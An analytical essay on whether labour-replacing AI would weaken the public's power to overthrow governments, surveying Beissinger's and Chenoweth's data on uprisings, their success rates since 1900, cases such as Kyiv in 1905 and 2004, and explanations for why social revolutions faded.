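# Does advanced AI make popular revolution less likely?

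## What counts as a popular revolution, and what makes one succeed?

A popular revolution is the removal of a government or regime through mass action outside its legal procedures. Crowds ended Ferdinand Marcos's rule in the Philippines in four days in 1986, and Egyptians in Tahrir Square forced out Hosni Mubarak in eighteen days in 2011. Because people can do this, or might seem about to, even a ruler who controls the courts and rigs elections has some reason to keep the public fairly content.

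Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI will take away the public's power to overthrow a government. They are usually responding to the argument that mass unemployment caused by machines would lead the public to force a new social contract, such as a universal income, as angry majorities have forced concessions before. They reply that those majorities won by weight of numbers. In the starkest version, a soldier shoots some of an unarmed crowd, and the rest reach him before he can reload. When the other guards see that the crowd is winning, they change sides to save themselves, and the regime falls. Labour-replacing AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI and robots able to do nearly all human work, including that of soldiers and police. It would prevent each of these steps. An employer could dismiss a striking workforce and lose no output. For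 each armed drone a crowd brought down, a hundred more could take off, and surveillance would identify the organisers before they had organised anything. On this view, the public would have no chance of removing a bad government, and the vote and the universal income would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

Much of this turns on how crowds beat governments in practice, and before that on which events to count.

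### Which events count

Mark Beissinger, a political scientist at Princeton, built a dataset of 345 revolutionary episodes for his book *The Revolutionary City* (2022). Interviewed by Laczó (2022), in *Mark R. Beissinger*, he defines a revolution as "a mass siege of an established government by its own population", with regime change and substantive political or social change as its goals. This definition doesn't require success, so his count includes failed attempts. To avoid confusion, this section calls any mass attempt to force out a government an uprising, and a successful one a popular revolution. Belarus had an uprising in 2020 but not a popular revolution, because Alexander Lukashenko remains in power. When Beissinger reports that revolutions have become more frequent, he means uprisings, whether or not they succeeded.

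An uprising differs from a very large protest in its aim. In *What Does Revolution Mean in the 21st Century*, Beissinger told Maisano that scholars now look for rival claims to sovereignty over the same state, an idea they take from Trotsky. In recent cases the rival claim is often only implicit, in that people reject the incumbent's right to rule but have no government of their own to offer.

A social revolution goes further and changes who owns and commands what. *The Evolving Study of Revolution* (Beissinger, 2023) quotes the sociologist Theda Skocpol's standard definition: "rapid, basic transformations of a society's state and class structures", carried through partly by mass revolts from below. One example is China in 1949, where the Communists had fought from remote countryside for 21 years before they could take the cities.

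Most of the events in the news belong to a different type, which Beissinger calls the urban civic revolution. This is a mostly unarmed uprising that gathers as many people as possible in a city centre to drive out a corrupt or despotic government. His archetype is Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, when crowds in Kyiv overturned a fraudulent presidential election and the opposition candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, came to power. The protesters in such an uprising agree that the government must go but may agree on little else.

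A coup is a seizure of power by people inside the state or its armed forces, as when Egyptian army officers deposed their king in 1952. It doesn't require a crowd, but the distinction between a coup and a popular revolution isn't always clear. In Egypt in 2011, the crowds were enormous and the army also had a key role in the outcome. Crowds have much of their effect by changing the minds of people inside the state, so many successful revolutions will look somewhat like coups when examined closely.

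In *What's New in Revolutions?*, a review of Beissinger's book, the sociologist Tarrow doubts that the other types are much purer. Tunisia's revolution began with economic grievances in the hinterland and only became an urban civic revolution as it neared the capital. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any argument that depends on sorting revolutions into types. It matters less for the question about AI, which requires only the broad category and some idea of how attempts succeed.

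### Three kinds of pressure

Unarmed people can hurt a government by disrupting the places it governs from, withholding the labour and taxes it depends on, and winning over its soldiers and police.

Disruption depends heavily on location. In Democracy Paradox's *Mark Beissinger on Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022), a podcast interview, Beissinger says that an urban civic revolt is statistically more likely to win the closer it gets to the chief executive's office. The interviewer reads out an account of Armenia's "velvet revolution", whose organisers decided against Yerevan's traditional Freedom Square because protesters could gather there without holding up traffic. They chose Republic Square instead, and their rallies blocked all six streets leading into it. After some days, shops run short of food, cash machines run out of notes and administration stops. But gathering near the centre of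 government also puts the crowd where the state has most of its police and troops, a trade-off Beissinger calls the proximity dilemma. The disruption also wears out the protesters, who are losing wages too. Rulers have noticed this, and in Belarus, on Beissinger's reading, the government waited until the crowds shrank and then moved in.

People can put pressure on a government without confronting it in public, by withholding their work, spending or cooperation. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) list boycotts, strikes and organised noncooperation, along with protests, as the methods of campaigns including those in Serbia in 2000, Ukraine in 2004–05 and Nepal in 2006. In theory, withholding works because a government pays its police out of revenue that other people's work produces, and it cannot easily shoot people for staying at home. But Beissinger told Democracy Paradox that 4% of a population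 could go on strike and fail to dislodge a regime, because success usually depends on large numbers of people gathering in a visible open space, where the regime's own supporters have to look at them. If so, the direct effect of losing the power to strike would be smaller than the argument about AI implies. Dependence on labour could still matter indirectly, by giving governments a reason to end a shutdown quickly and not to kill a large part of their workforce.

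Defection means that soldiers, police or officials refuse to carry out a ruler's orders or change sides. Beissinger said that urban revolutions depend on it, and he described two routes to it. A larger crowd includes more people with relatives, friends or colleagues in government, and those ties pull officials towards the challengers. A massacre in the middle of a capital may also bring out people who had stayed at home, so officials have a selfish reason to hesitate before ordering one. In *Power and persuasion*, Binnendijk and Marovic (2006) found that the organisers of Serbia's Otpor movement against Slobodan Milošević and of the Orange Revolution in Ukraine had explicit strategies to make repression more damaging to the government and security forces less willing to use violence. The organisers combined persuasion and deterrence differently for each institution. Opposition leaders are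 often in contact with officials before the crowds gather, as Yushchenko was with the head of Ukraine's secret police.

### Kyiv in 1905 and 2004

*Revolution by the numbers* (Beissinger, 2024) compares two uprisings that used the same square. In October 1905, after waves of strikes and amid peasant unrest in the surrounding countryside, 20,000 people gathered there to demand the resignation of Tsar Nicholas II. When they refused to disperse, mounted Cossacks charged them, and twelve demonstrators and ten soldiers died. Pogroms against the city's Jews began that evening and killed another 47 people. A council of workers' deputies started preparing for armed revolt with revolvers, hunting guns and garden spades. Soldiers from the garrison mutinied and paraded through the city until loyal troops surrounded them and opened fire, killing 40 and wounding 200. The council still launched its insurrection,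 which the authorities crushed after four days.

In 2004, people gathered on the Maidan, a square in Kyiv, to protest a stolen election. The protest grew from 200,000 people to almost a million, in a city of 2.5 million. The government considered a crackdown but backed off because it feared what violence against such a large crowd might trigger. It gave in after seventeen days of round-the-clock protest that paralysed the country. One person died, apparently of a heart attack.

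In 1905, the revolutionaries had all three kinds of pressure: strikes, a crowd in the right place, and defections from part of the garrison. They lost because enough troops stayed loyal to suppress the mutineers first and the workers afterwards. Some defection is therefore not enough if the remaining units can still suppress the uprising, and whether they can depends on how large it is.

Beissinger attributes many of the differences between the two years to urbanisation, which made a crowd of a million possible. This is plausible, but two cases a century apart differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The tsar could lose control of Kyiv for a week and still draw troops from the rest of his empire. Ukraine in 2004 was a hybrid regime, with real elections alongside a good deal of dictatorship, and Beissinger considers hybrids the most vulnerable kind. Governments had also become much less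 willing to kill. Beissinger told Maisano that an unarmed crowd's attempt to bring down a government was six times as likely to end in deaths in the early 1900s as it is today.

Accounts also differ on how close 2004 came to ending like 1905. *How Top Spies in Ukraine Changed the Nation's Path* (Chivers 2005), in the New York Times, reports that on the night of 28 November more than 10,000 Interior Ministry troops scrambled to their trucks, 3,000 of them with guns, and that their commanders had handed out ammunition and tear gas within 45 minutes. It gives senior intelligence officers much of the credit for averting a crackdown. The Jamestown Foundation's *Did Ukraine's Security Service Really Prevent Bloodshed During the Orange Revolution?* is sceptical. It argues that an important military district in the west of the country and much of the Interior Ministry had already gone over to Yushchenko,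 and that 10,000 men would have been too few against such crowds. The troops' commander later called the whole movement an exercise. An intelligence official insisted that it was a real advance on Kyiv, but he was defending a colleague, and his version reflected well on his service.

In 2004, the size of the crowd raised the number of troops a crackdown would need, and defection lowered the number the government could count on. On either account, nobody overran soldiers while they reloaded, so the argument about AI describes the mechanism badly. Correcting it hardly helps the public, because both effects depend on repression needing large numbers of willing people, and labour-replacing AI might end that need.

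### What "less likely" could mean

The claim that advanced AI makes popular revolution less likely could mean that there might be fewer uprisings, that just as many might occur but fewer succeed, or that rulers might stop fearing uprisings and so stop making concessions to prevent them. People often switch between these claims, even though evidence for one can be evidence against another.

The number of successful revolutions is the number of uprisings times their success rate, so if uprisings double, the success rate has to more than halve before revolutions become rarer. Suppose there are ten uprisings in one decade and five succeed. In the next decade, organising a crowd is easier but rulers have learned how to handle crowds, and there are twenty uprisings. If only four succeed, there are fewer revolutions than before, but six successes would mean more revolutions even though the success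 rate had fallen from 50% to 30%. Beissinger described a similar pattern in 2022, when he told Laczó that new episodes were still growing more frequent while their success rate had dropped. Those two trends alone don't show whether successful revolutions had become fewer.

The threat is harder to observe, because when it works there is no uprising. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 100 and believes that refusing some reform carries a 10% risk that the public will overthrow him. He should accept the reform if what he gives up is worth less than 10 to him. If new technology cuts the risk to 1%, he should refuse any reform that means giving up more than 1. A count of uprisings might be zero in both cases, even though the public has lost nine-tenths of its bargaining power. The example is crude, since rulers don't calculate like that and some would rather lose power than share it, but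 it shows two things that matter for reading the historical record.

A ruler's decision to make concessions depends on how likely he thinks he is to survive an uprising. If he overrates his new machines, he may stop conceding too early, provoke an uprising and lose. Where the public is plainly strong, a sensible ruler concedes before an uprising starts, so the uprisings that do occur tend to be those the ruler expected to survive. Because of this selection effect, a low success rate among observed uprisings is compatible with a public that still gets much of what it wants.

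The argument about AI is mostly about the threat of revolution. The worry is that the majority would keep its income and its vote only as long as rulers allowed it, which could happen without a single failed uprising. Revolutions are destructive and often disappoint the people who make them, so one can consistently hope for few of them and still want rulers to keep fearing one.

### Current AI and labour-replacing AI

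Current AI means the systems in use by late 2026, such as face recognition, language models and partly autonomous drones. These systems mainly help a government learn who its opponents are. It still needs people to do most of the policing, keep the economy running and pay taxes. Beissinger told Democracy Paradox that digital technology was highly disruptive to regimes until about 2015, and that states have since learned to use it to identify dissenters and head off revolts. He was speaking in early 2022 about digital tools in general, before the current generation of AI systems. Such tools mostly affect whether an uprising starts and how large it grows. Whether they help or hinder uprisings in these ways is uncertain, since Beissinger also says digital networks make it much easier to assemble a diverse, leaderless crowd.

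With the cameras and software of 2026, the Ukrainian government of November 2004 could have identified many of the protesters on Maidan, but it would still have needed more than 10,000 men willing to go there. Labour-replacing AI would change that. A government that could manufacture its police would not have to worry about whether they had relatives in the crowd, and if machines also produced its revenue, it could let a strike run for years. Disruption might lose a little less of its force, because even an automated state needs data centres and power lines, and crowds can block the roads to them. The people who would presumably still give the machines their orders could also fall out with one another. But the public itself would have far less power over the government than in any past uprising on record.

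The two cases also need different evidence. Researchers can study the effects of current AI by looking at what happened to protests where governments adopted it. Nobody has labour-replacing AI, so the case about its effects rests on models, comparisons with earlier changes in weapons and in the demand for labour, and reasoning about incentives. Extending the recent trend in success rates won't settle that case, because the governments behind that trend all depended on human soldiers and taxpayers.

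## Have popular revolutions become rarer?

Attempts at revolution have not become rarer. By Beissinger's count, people tried to force out their governments more often between 1985 and 2014 than earlier in the twentieth century. But the share of attempts that succeed has fallen, and it was unusually low in the 2010s. Whether successful revolutions have become rarer depends on whether the fall in the success rate outweighs the rise in attempts, and the answer differs for armed and unarmed revolts.

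### Attempts since 1900

Beissinger's dataset runs from 1900 to 2014, and his requirement of a "mass siege" excludes many protests. *Codebook for Revolutions Dataset* (Ustyuzhanin, Korotayev and Semichev, 2024) reproduces his example of a protest that falls just short, the Russian protests of 2011–12 against electoral fraud. Up to 100,000 people turned out in Moscow, and some called for Vladimir Putin's resignation. But they met in a square they had agreed on with the government, voiced their demands and went home, and the movement paused over the summer so that activists could take their holidays. Beissinger calls this a quasi-revolutionary protest and doesn't count it.

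Grinin and Grinin reproduce averages that Beissinger published in 2017: 2.44 new episodes a year in 1900–1949, 2.80 in 1950–1984 and 4.10 in 1985–2014. These averages imply 122, 98 and 123 episodes, or 343 in all. That is two fewer than in his 2022 book, so he probably added two cases before publishing it.

*The Revolutionary City* (Thomson 2023), a review of Beissinger's book of the same name, reports that revolutionary episodes became steadily more frequent from 1900, and that the growth was faster after 1990. Much of the recent growth came from the collapse of communism. Without its 19 episodes, the average for the last period drops from 4.10 to 3.47 a year. If episodes were independent random events, chance could easily produce the remaining gap between 2.80 and 3.47, which is about one and a half standard errors. Episodes also aren't independent. Beissinger found in *Location and Rebellion*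 that almost half of urban episodes occurred within an international wave of revolutions, against 14% of rural ones, so two or three waves can shift a thirty-year average. But earlier periods had waves too, so leaving out only the biggest one isn't a fair test. The rise is probably real but smaller than the headline averages suggest.

The rise in the number of revolutions is also less impressive given that there are now more governments to overthrow. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, so a given government may be no more likely to face an uprising than it was a century ago. The comparison is imperfect because people in colonies also revolted. Rebels demanded independence in 35% of Beissinger's episodes, and demanded only independence in 18%. The total number of episodes rose even though decolonisation removed many of the occasions for such revolts.

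The kind of uprising has changed more than the number. Social revolutions make up less than a quarter of all episodes, and Beissinger told Laczó that there had been no really new ones since the mid-1990s, with the Chiapas rebellion in Mexico among the last. Urban civic revolutions are now the most common kind, at about two-fifths of all episodes since 1985. Three-quarters of urban episodes were armed before 1985, but only a quarter have been since. If "revolution" means peasants or workers seizing land and factories, then revolutions have almost disappeared, but attempts to bring down governments have not.

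Other counts that cover the years after 2014 support Beissinger's remark that uprisings were still becoming more frequent. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that 96 nonviolent campaigns to remove a national leadership or win independence began in the 2010s, up from the previous record of 60 in the 2000s. *Revolutionary and Quasi-revolutionary Episodes Dataset RAQED (2000-2025), V1.4* (Ustyuzhanin, Semichev and colleagues, 2026) lists 253 episodes in 108 countries, or almost ten a year. That is more than twice Beissinger's rate, but the two series can't be joined into one trend because RAQED includes quasi-revolutionary protests and counts any episode that drew more than 1,000 people at its peak.

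### How often attempts succeed

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, maintains the most widely used data on how often popular campaigns succeed. The data cover 628 maximalist campaigns, which seek to overthrow a government or win territorial independence, between 1900 and 2019. Of these, 303 involved organised armed resistance and 325 relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods. A campaign counts as successful if it achieves that goal within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the armed ones succeeded. Another 16% of the nonviolent campaigns and 12% of the armed ones won limited concessions.

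The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010 and reached 65% in the 1990s. Since 2010, Chenoweth finds, less than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of armed ones have succeeded. Chenoweth gave Nicholasen similar figures of 33% and 10% in *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, based on an earlier version of the data that ran to 2017.

The success rate was low in the 2010s by any standard, but it was also exceptionally high in the 1990s. It halved between those two decades, to about a third, but the fall is much smaller when measured from the low end of the preceding decades, which was a little over 40%. Much of what people describe as a collapse is the end of an unusually favourable period after the Cold War.

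The start of the decline is uncertain too. The abstract of *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which introduces another version of the same data, dates it from 2001, but Chenoweth told Nicholasen that nonviolent resistance was "impressively effective" in the first decade of the 2000s. Both could be true if the rate fell slowly from a high level at first and then more quickly. The date matters to anyone who blames the decline on digital surveillance, because a decline that began in 2001 would predate nearly all such surveillance.

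*Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) reports that 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020 succeeded, or 46%. This more recent figure doesn't show that success rates have recovered, because it combines the 1990s, when rates were high, with the 2010s, when they were low. The paper also mentions 209 campaigns, ten more than it tabulates. Depending on how those ten ended, the rate would be between 44% and 48%. The paper focuses on young people. Campaigns in which people under thirty made up more than half of the front line succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 32% where young people had a moderate presence.

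At the other extreme, Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab states that mass movements demanding democracy "have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010". Chenoweth's own figure for nearly the same period implies that about two-thirds of nonviolent campaigns fell short of outright success. The reason for the difference is unclear because the Lab doesn't define defeat or give the number of cases. Including armed campaigns would not fully explain it. With success rates of 34% for nonviolent campaigns and 8% for armed ones, the overall rate would be 10% only if more than nine in ten campaigns were armed, but nonviolent campaigns were more common in the 2010s.

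The likelier explanation is that the Lab counts only movements for democracy and judges them by whether they achieved it. The uprisings in Egypt in 2011 and Sudan in 2019 each removed a dictator, so they count as successes under Chenoweth's definition. But within a few years the army had taken power in both countries, which a democracy movement could fairly call a defeat. If this explanation is right, the 90% figure measures how often uprisings have failed to produce lasting democracy, and is not the failure rate of popular revolutions.

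### The 3.5 percent rule

Chenoweth also proposed the well-known 3.5 percent rule, that no government has withstood a campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth based the rule on campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and later acknowledged two exceptions, a 1962 revolt in Brunei and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011.

Bahrain is a large exception. Ustyuzhanin, Semichev and Korotayev (2025), in *New Opportunities for Analyzing Revolutions*, put peak participation there at 300,000, or about a quarter of the population. Crowd estimates are often too high, but even a fifth of that number would have passed the threshold, and the government still crushed the movement.

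A campaign can also win with less than 3.5% of the population taking part. The same source's estimate for Tunisia in 2010–11, when the president fled, is also 300,000 people, less than 3% of Tunisians. The crowd of almost a million in Kyiv in 2004 was about 2% of Ukraine's population.

Even without the exceptions, the 3.5% rule would be weak evidence about what causes victory. Very few campaigns get that large, so a perfect record among them could be partly luck. Crowds also grow when a government is visibly losing, because joining becomes safer and people want to be on the winning side. Some of the largest crowds therefore form because a campaign is already succeeding. Getting 3.5% of a country onto the streets might give a campaign no special advantage against a confident government with loyal troops.

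Size still matters, and campaigns have been getting smaller. Chenoweth finds that the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2% of the population at its peak in the 1980s and 2.7% in the 1990s, but only 1.3% since 2010. This decline is easy to miss in absolute numbers, because a crowd of a million looks overwhelming on television but may be a small share of a large country's population.

### Uprisings since 2022

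These success rates all end by 2020, so the table lists prominent cases from then to the start of 2026. Most come from Chenoweth and Cebul's survey of protests led by Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s onwards).

| Country | Date | Outcome | In power at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 2022 | President fled and resigned | Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who won the 2024 election |
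| Bangladesh | 2024 | Prime minister fled after security forces killed hundreds | Provisional government preparing elections |
| Kenya | 2024–25 | Government dropped a tax bill but stayed; dozens died in each year | President William Ruto |
| Serbia | From 2024 | Protests still going after more than a year | President Aleksandar Vučić |
| Nepal | 2025 | Government fell after deadly riots | Interim government, with elections due in March |
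| Madagascar | 2025 | Army seized power after the protests | Military government |
| Morocco | 2025 | Police arrested thousands | The monarchy |
| Peru | 2025 | Congress removed the president | José Jerí, whose resignation protesters also demanded |
| Tanzania | 2025 | Crackdown after an election left more than 1,000 dead | President Samia Suluhu Hassan |
| Bulgaria | 2025 | Cabinet resigned | Outgoing cabinet, pending a replacement |
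| Iran | From December 2025 | Security forces suppressed the protests in January 2026 | The Islamic Republic |

A leader or government lost office in six of the eleven countries, which would be a better record than in the 2010s. But only three of the six cases, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh and Nepal, are fairly clear popular revolutions. In Peru and Bulgaria, crowds applied pressure, but the leader or government lost office through constitutional procedures. Madagascar's protests ended in a coup.

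The failures are also hard to classify. Kenyans first protested over a finance bill. Moroccans wanted better hospitals and schools and did not demand an end to the monarchy, so it would be odd to count their protests as a failed revolution. The success rate in this table could be anywhere from about a third to well over half, depending on which cases one counts.

The cases also aren't a representative sample, because uprisings are more likely to become famous if they topple someone or end in a massacre. An attempt that drew a few thousand people to a provincial capital and failed within a week would not be included here. The recent victories do show that unarmed crowds could still bring down governments in the mid-2020s, including one that had killed hundreds of protesters a few weeks earlier. Chenoweth and Cebul consider these upheavals noteworthy because governments had otherwise tended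 to have the upper hand in this period. It will be clearer whether the success rate has recovered once someone has coded the obscure cases too.

### How far to trust the counts

The most serious problem with the historical data is that it misses failed uprisings. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues argue that Chenoweth's dataset selects for prolonged campaigns. Citing a replication by Dworschak, they also argue that it suffers from a "streetlight effect", meaning that researchers find the events that were easy to see, which are mostly the successful ones. Some uprisings are very short, such as the one that removed Côte d'Ivoire's military ruler in two days in October 2000. If the same crowd had lost, there might have been no campaign to record.

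If this gap were constant, it would raise the success rate in every decade without changing the trend, but it probably isn't constant. Chenoweth suggests that better information technology may be one reason for the recent growth in recorded campaigns, because events that once went unreported now reach the news. A researcher working decades later could easily miss a failed protest in a small country in 1965, whereas its equivalent in 2015 left thousands of videos. Better coverage of failures would make attempts appear to rise and the success rate appear to fall, even if neither had changed. It is unknown how much of each trend this explains. Better coverage seems unlikely to explain most of the drop after 2010, since coverage was already good in the 2000s, but it is a reason to distrust comparisons with the 1960s.

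Another difficulty is the one-year limit on success. Syria's nonviolent campaign of 2011 failed within the year and became a civil war, and the government that defeated it fell to armed rebels in December 2024. The rule implies that this was a failure followed by a separate success, but one could also see it as a single revolution that took thirteen years. The limit also can't be applied properly to the newest cases. Of the 628 campaigns, 63 had not ended when Chenoweth calculated the rates, and they count as neither wins nor losses until they end.

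Yearly success rates are almost useless. Fifteen nonviolent campaigns began in 2019, so one more victory would move that year's rate by almost seven percentage points. Rates by decade are more reliable because each decade has several dozen campaigns, and chance alone would rarely turn a rate of 65% into one of 34%. Clustering makes the decade rates slightly less reliable, because ten governments falling in one wave are weaker evidence than ten falling for unrelated reasons.

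Finally, some revolutions end in a coup. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues code these separately as "coupvolutions", in which mass mobilisation comes first and sympathetic officers then seize power and grant many of the protesters' demands. Their example from Ecuador lasted two days in January 2000, drew between 20,000 and 40,000 people at its peak, and counts as a full success.

Counting this as a success is defensible, since the president did fall and might not have without the crowd. But it is weaker evidence of popular power than the resignation of a ruler whose army stayed in barracks, because the officers choose whether to act and may want something different from what the protesters want. Counting coupvolutions as victories overstates the public's power, but leaving them out would ignore one of the main ways crowds have removed rulers.

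### The number of successes

Successes are worth counting directly because they are probably the most reliably recorded outcomes in these datasets, since researchers rarely overlook the fall of a government. Chenoweth's figures allow a rough estimate of the number of successful unarmed campaigns.

Of the 96 unarmed campaigns that began in the 2010s, up to 39 may still have been undecided when the decade ended. If a third of the other 57 succeeded, that makes 19 successes. If a third of all 96 eventually succeed, the total will be 32. The 2000s had 60 campaigns and a success rate somewhere between 40% and 65%, which gives 24 to 39 successes. These ranges overlap, so successful unarmed revolutions either became somewhat less common in the 2010s or stayed about level. The increase in attempts made up for much of the fall in the success rate, and possibly all of it.

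Popular revolutions have become more common than they were in the more distant past. Excluding the last two decades from the total of 325 leaves 169 nonviolent campaigns for the twentieth century, or about 17 a decade. Even at the 1990s success rate of 65%, 17 campaigns would have produced 11 victories, and the 2010s had at least 19. Failed campaigns missing from the data don't affect this comparison much, but it includes campaigns for independence as well as those against a country's own rulers.

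By contrast, new insurgencies have become rarer since the 1970s, and those that do start now seldom win. The Taliban's victory in 2021 and the Syrian rebels' victory in 2024 were exceptions.

A government that faced an unarmed uprising in the 2010s had about two chances in three of surviving it, compared with about one in three in the 1990s. Rulers also care about whether an uprising will happen at all. With 19 to 32 successful uprisings in a decade across 193 countries, the average government has a 1% to 2% risk of losing to one each year, or very roughly one in four over a twenty-year rule. The risk is much lower in rich democracies and tightly run dictatorships, but at the end of the 2010s the public was still dangerous enough that many other rulers had reason to placate it.

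## Why did social revolutions fade, and why do more uprisings now fail?

Social revolutions stopped winning power around 1980, and unarmed uprisings began to fail more often two or three decades later. The two declines probably have different causes. The first came mostly from changes in who lived on the land and how well the state could reach them. The causes of the second are more disputed. Some researchers think movements have become weaker, and others think governments have become better at defeating them. Only the second decline is recent enough for AI to have contributed, and most of its plausible causes predate AI.

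### The shrinking peasantry

Any explanation of the first decline must also account for the peak before it. In *No Other Way Out*, the sociologist Jeff Goodwin (2001) counts more social revolutions during the Cold War than in all of history before the Second World War. Literacy and industry had been spreading for a long time by then, so steady modernisation can't fully explain the decline.

Skocpol's theory places social revolutions in agrarian-bureaucratic societies, where a government and a landed elite share the surplus that peasants produce. Beissinger told Maisano that several changes broke up these societies in the twentieth century. Communist revolutions wiped out the landlords in about a third of the world. Other governments redistributed land to prevent such revolutions. New crops and methods let farmers in some countries produce more. Millions of people also moved to cities, typically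 young men, who are the most likely to join an armed rebellion. The villagers who stayed were older and more often female, and many lived partly on urban wages. Land is still very unequally distributed in much of the world, but fewer people now depend on getting land.

Governments gave land away because they feared revolution, and these reforms prevented some revolutions. The decline in revolutions is therefore not clear evidence that popular power fell, since the threat of revolution had won people land.

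The shrinking peasantry also doesn't explain why social revolution failed to return to the cities, where it had mostly taken place in the nineteenth century. Parisian workers built barricades in crowded districts close to the centre of power until the government replaced those districts with wide boulevards. Engels already thought armed rebels in a city were at a great disadvantage against the state's firepower. Castro called the city the "graveyard of revolutionaries", as Beissinger notes in *Location and Rebellion*.

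A very large crowd can succeed in a city, but it needs demands that almost everyone can support. Removing a corrupt president is one, whereas taking property from one class to give to another splits the crowd and gives the losers a reason to fight. People in cities may also resent different things. An LSE article (2024) cites surveys in which city dwellers were much less likely than villagers to think bribing an official could be justified. Beissinger doesn't rule out a new kind of social revolution, since inequality is still severe, but he expects it would have to rely on large crowds and ask for less.

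### Stronger states

Skocpol argued that a social revolution requires the state's administration and army to break down first. She approvingly quoted the historian Christopher Lasch: "not oppression but weakness breeds revolution". Goodwin similarly expected revolutions where the government's police and officials control only part of the country. If they are right, the spread of roads, schools and police posts would by itself have made social revolutions rarer.

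Beissinger tested this with data on 165 independent countries from 1900 to 2014, controlling for income, population, time and level of democracy. The results supported the theory for rural revolutions, which were more likely where the government had few soldiers for its population, a weak tax system and a biased or careless administration. They were also more likely where the government controlled less of its territory and where roads, post offices and primary schooling were scarce.

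None of these weaknesses predicted urban revolutions. Countries with denser roads tended to have more of them, presumably because good roads come with better communications. Countries with urban revolutions also had more soldiers per head than most. Timing mattered much more in cities. Almost three-quarters of urban revolutions coincided with a political reform, an election under authoritarian rule, a financial crisis, a foreign war or an international wave of revolutions, compared with 44% of rural ones. With other factors held constant, the risk of an urban revolution more than quadrupled when any of these was present.

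This tests Skocpol's theory only indirectly, because it sorts revolutions by location rather than by the rebels' aims. Some rural rebels wanted only independence, but the social revolutionaries of the mid-twentieth century mostly fought from the countryside, and stronger states took away their refuge there. The same results suggest that ordinary state-building has done little to stop crowds from gathering in capitals. To stop them, AI would have to do something that more soldiers, taxes and post offices did not.

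### The end of communist support

The collapse of communism came too late to explain well why social revolutions faded. Beissinger told Maisano that no social revolution had won power since the late 1970s or early 1980s, about a decade before the Soviet Union collapsed. In his view, the Soviet Union armed revolutionaries but did not create revolutions. Wayne Smith, in a study of Central America listed in Goodwin's bibliography, concluded that the Soviet Union and Cuba were of secondary importance there.

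The end of the Cold War better explains why so few new attempts followed. Chenoweth points out that the two superpowers had armed and financed dozens of rebel groups, and that outside support fell sharply when the Soviet Union broke up. Revolutionaries also lost the example of a superpower built on their programme, which may have mattered as much as the weapons.

In Nepal, peasants and a weak state were enough to sustain a revolutionary war without a superpower's help. Maoist rebels began the war in 1996, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, in a poor and mostly rural country where the state barely reached many villages. Ten years later they joined forces with an urban uprising against the king. But even these rebels took office by winning the most seats in a 2008 election, not by capturing the capital.

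### Elections, wealth or welfare?

Goodwin thinks elections defuse revolutionary movements. "The ballot box has been the coffin of revolutionaries", he wrote in 2003. People who can vote a government out in a few years have little reason to risk their lives to remove it now, and opposition leaders who can win office legally have something to lose by rebelling. Che Guevara gave a similar warning in his manual on guerrilla warfare, though Goodwin notes that Guevara later abandoned the view. Fain (2024) quotes Goodwin's line in *Never Ending Revolutions* to dispute it.

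The record mostly supports Goodwin. Beissinger told Maisano that revolutions of every kind become very rare above a certain level of democracy. Fain accepts that most consolidated democracies have had none so far, but argues that revolutionary waves can still reach them. His example is the Occupy movement of 2011–12, which drew inspiration from Egypt and spread from New York to Spain, Canada, Israel and elsewhere. This is weak evidence against Goodwin, because the Occupy crowds didn't seriously try to bring down those governments.

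Democratic backsliding is Fain's better objection. Elections protect a government from revolt only as long as people believe they can change it by voting. Jack Goldstone, a historical sociologist, goes further in ECPS's *The World’s Descent into Authoritarianism May Trigger a Revolutionary Movement*. He thinks a revolutionary movement has already begun inside the democracies, as citizens reject institutions they see as corrupt and self-serving. Most of those citizens have so far turned to new parties and candidates, which means they are still seeking change through elections, even if some of the people they elect later weaken those elections.

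Rich democracies have elections, wealth and welfare all at once, so we can't tell which of the three matters most to their stability. Countries that have only some of these are more informative. Elections alone evidently aren't enough to prevent an uprising, since crowds drove out the governments of Sri Lanka in 2022 and Nepal in 2025 even though both countries had competitive elections. Wealth and public spending aren't enough either. Bahrain in 2011 was rich and spent heavily on public services, but its people couldn't vote out the ruling family, and it had one of the largest uprisings on record relative to its population.

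Income also seems to affect the two kinds of revolution differently. According to International Policy Digest's review of his book, Beissinger links social revolutions to inequality, poverty and underdevelopment. Rising incomes therefore probably helped to end them. Urban civic revolutions are most common in countries with lower-middle incomes. Beissinger told Maisano that this income level, together with high corruption, moderate repression, a long-serving leader and a lack of oil, predicts about 80% of them. These conditions also predict many revolutions that never happened.

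The effect of welfare is the hardest to isolate. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists, and pensions and unemployment pay plausibly make people less desperate. But the United States has avoided revolution with a much smaller welfare state than Sweden's. Oil revenue appears to protect governments, which suggests that spending on citizens can prevent some unrest even without free elections, although oil money also pays for police. On this evidence, elections that can remove a government are probably the main protection against revolution, and wealth helps by making those elections more secure and giving voters more to lose.

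Rich democracies also have older populations. The political scientist Henrik Urdal found in 2006 that countries where young people made up a larger share of the adult population had a higher risk of armed conflict. Ageing may help explain why Germany and Japan are calm. It can't explain much of what has happened elsewhere because, as Chenoweth notes, youth populations are still growing in much of the world, and in some places record numbers of educated young people are out of work.

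### Do people who exploit themselves revolt?

In *Why Revolution Is No Longer Possible* (2015), the philosopher Byung-Chul Han gives a psychological explanation for the calm of rich societies. Factory workers, he argues, knew who exploited them and could unite against the owner. People now treat themselves as small businesses, compete with everyone around them and drive themselves harder than a foreman would. When they fail, they blame themselves and become depressed. He considers this system very stable because it works by seduction and leaves people with no visible oppressor to overthrow. His main example is South Korea after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, where he sees conformity, burnout and a very high suicide rate but hardly any resistance.

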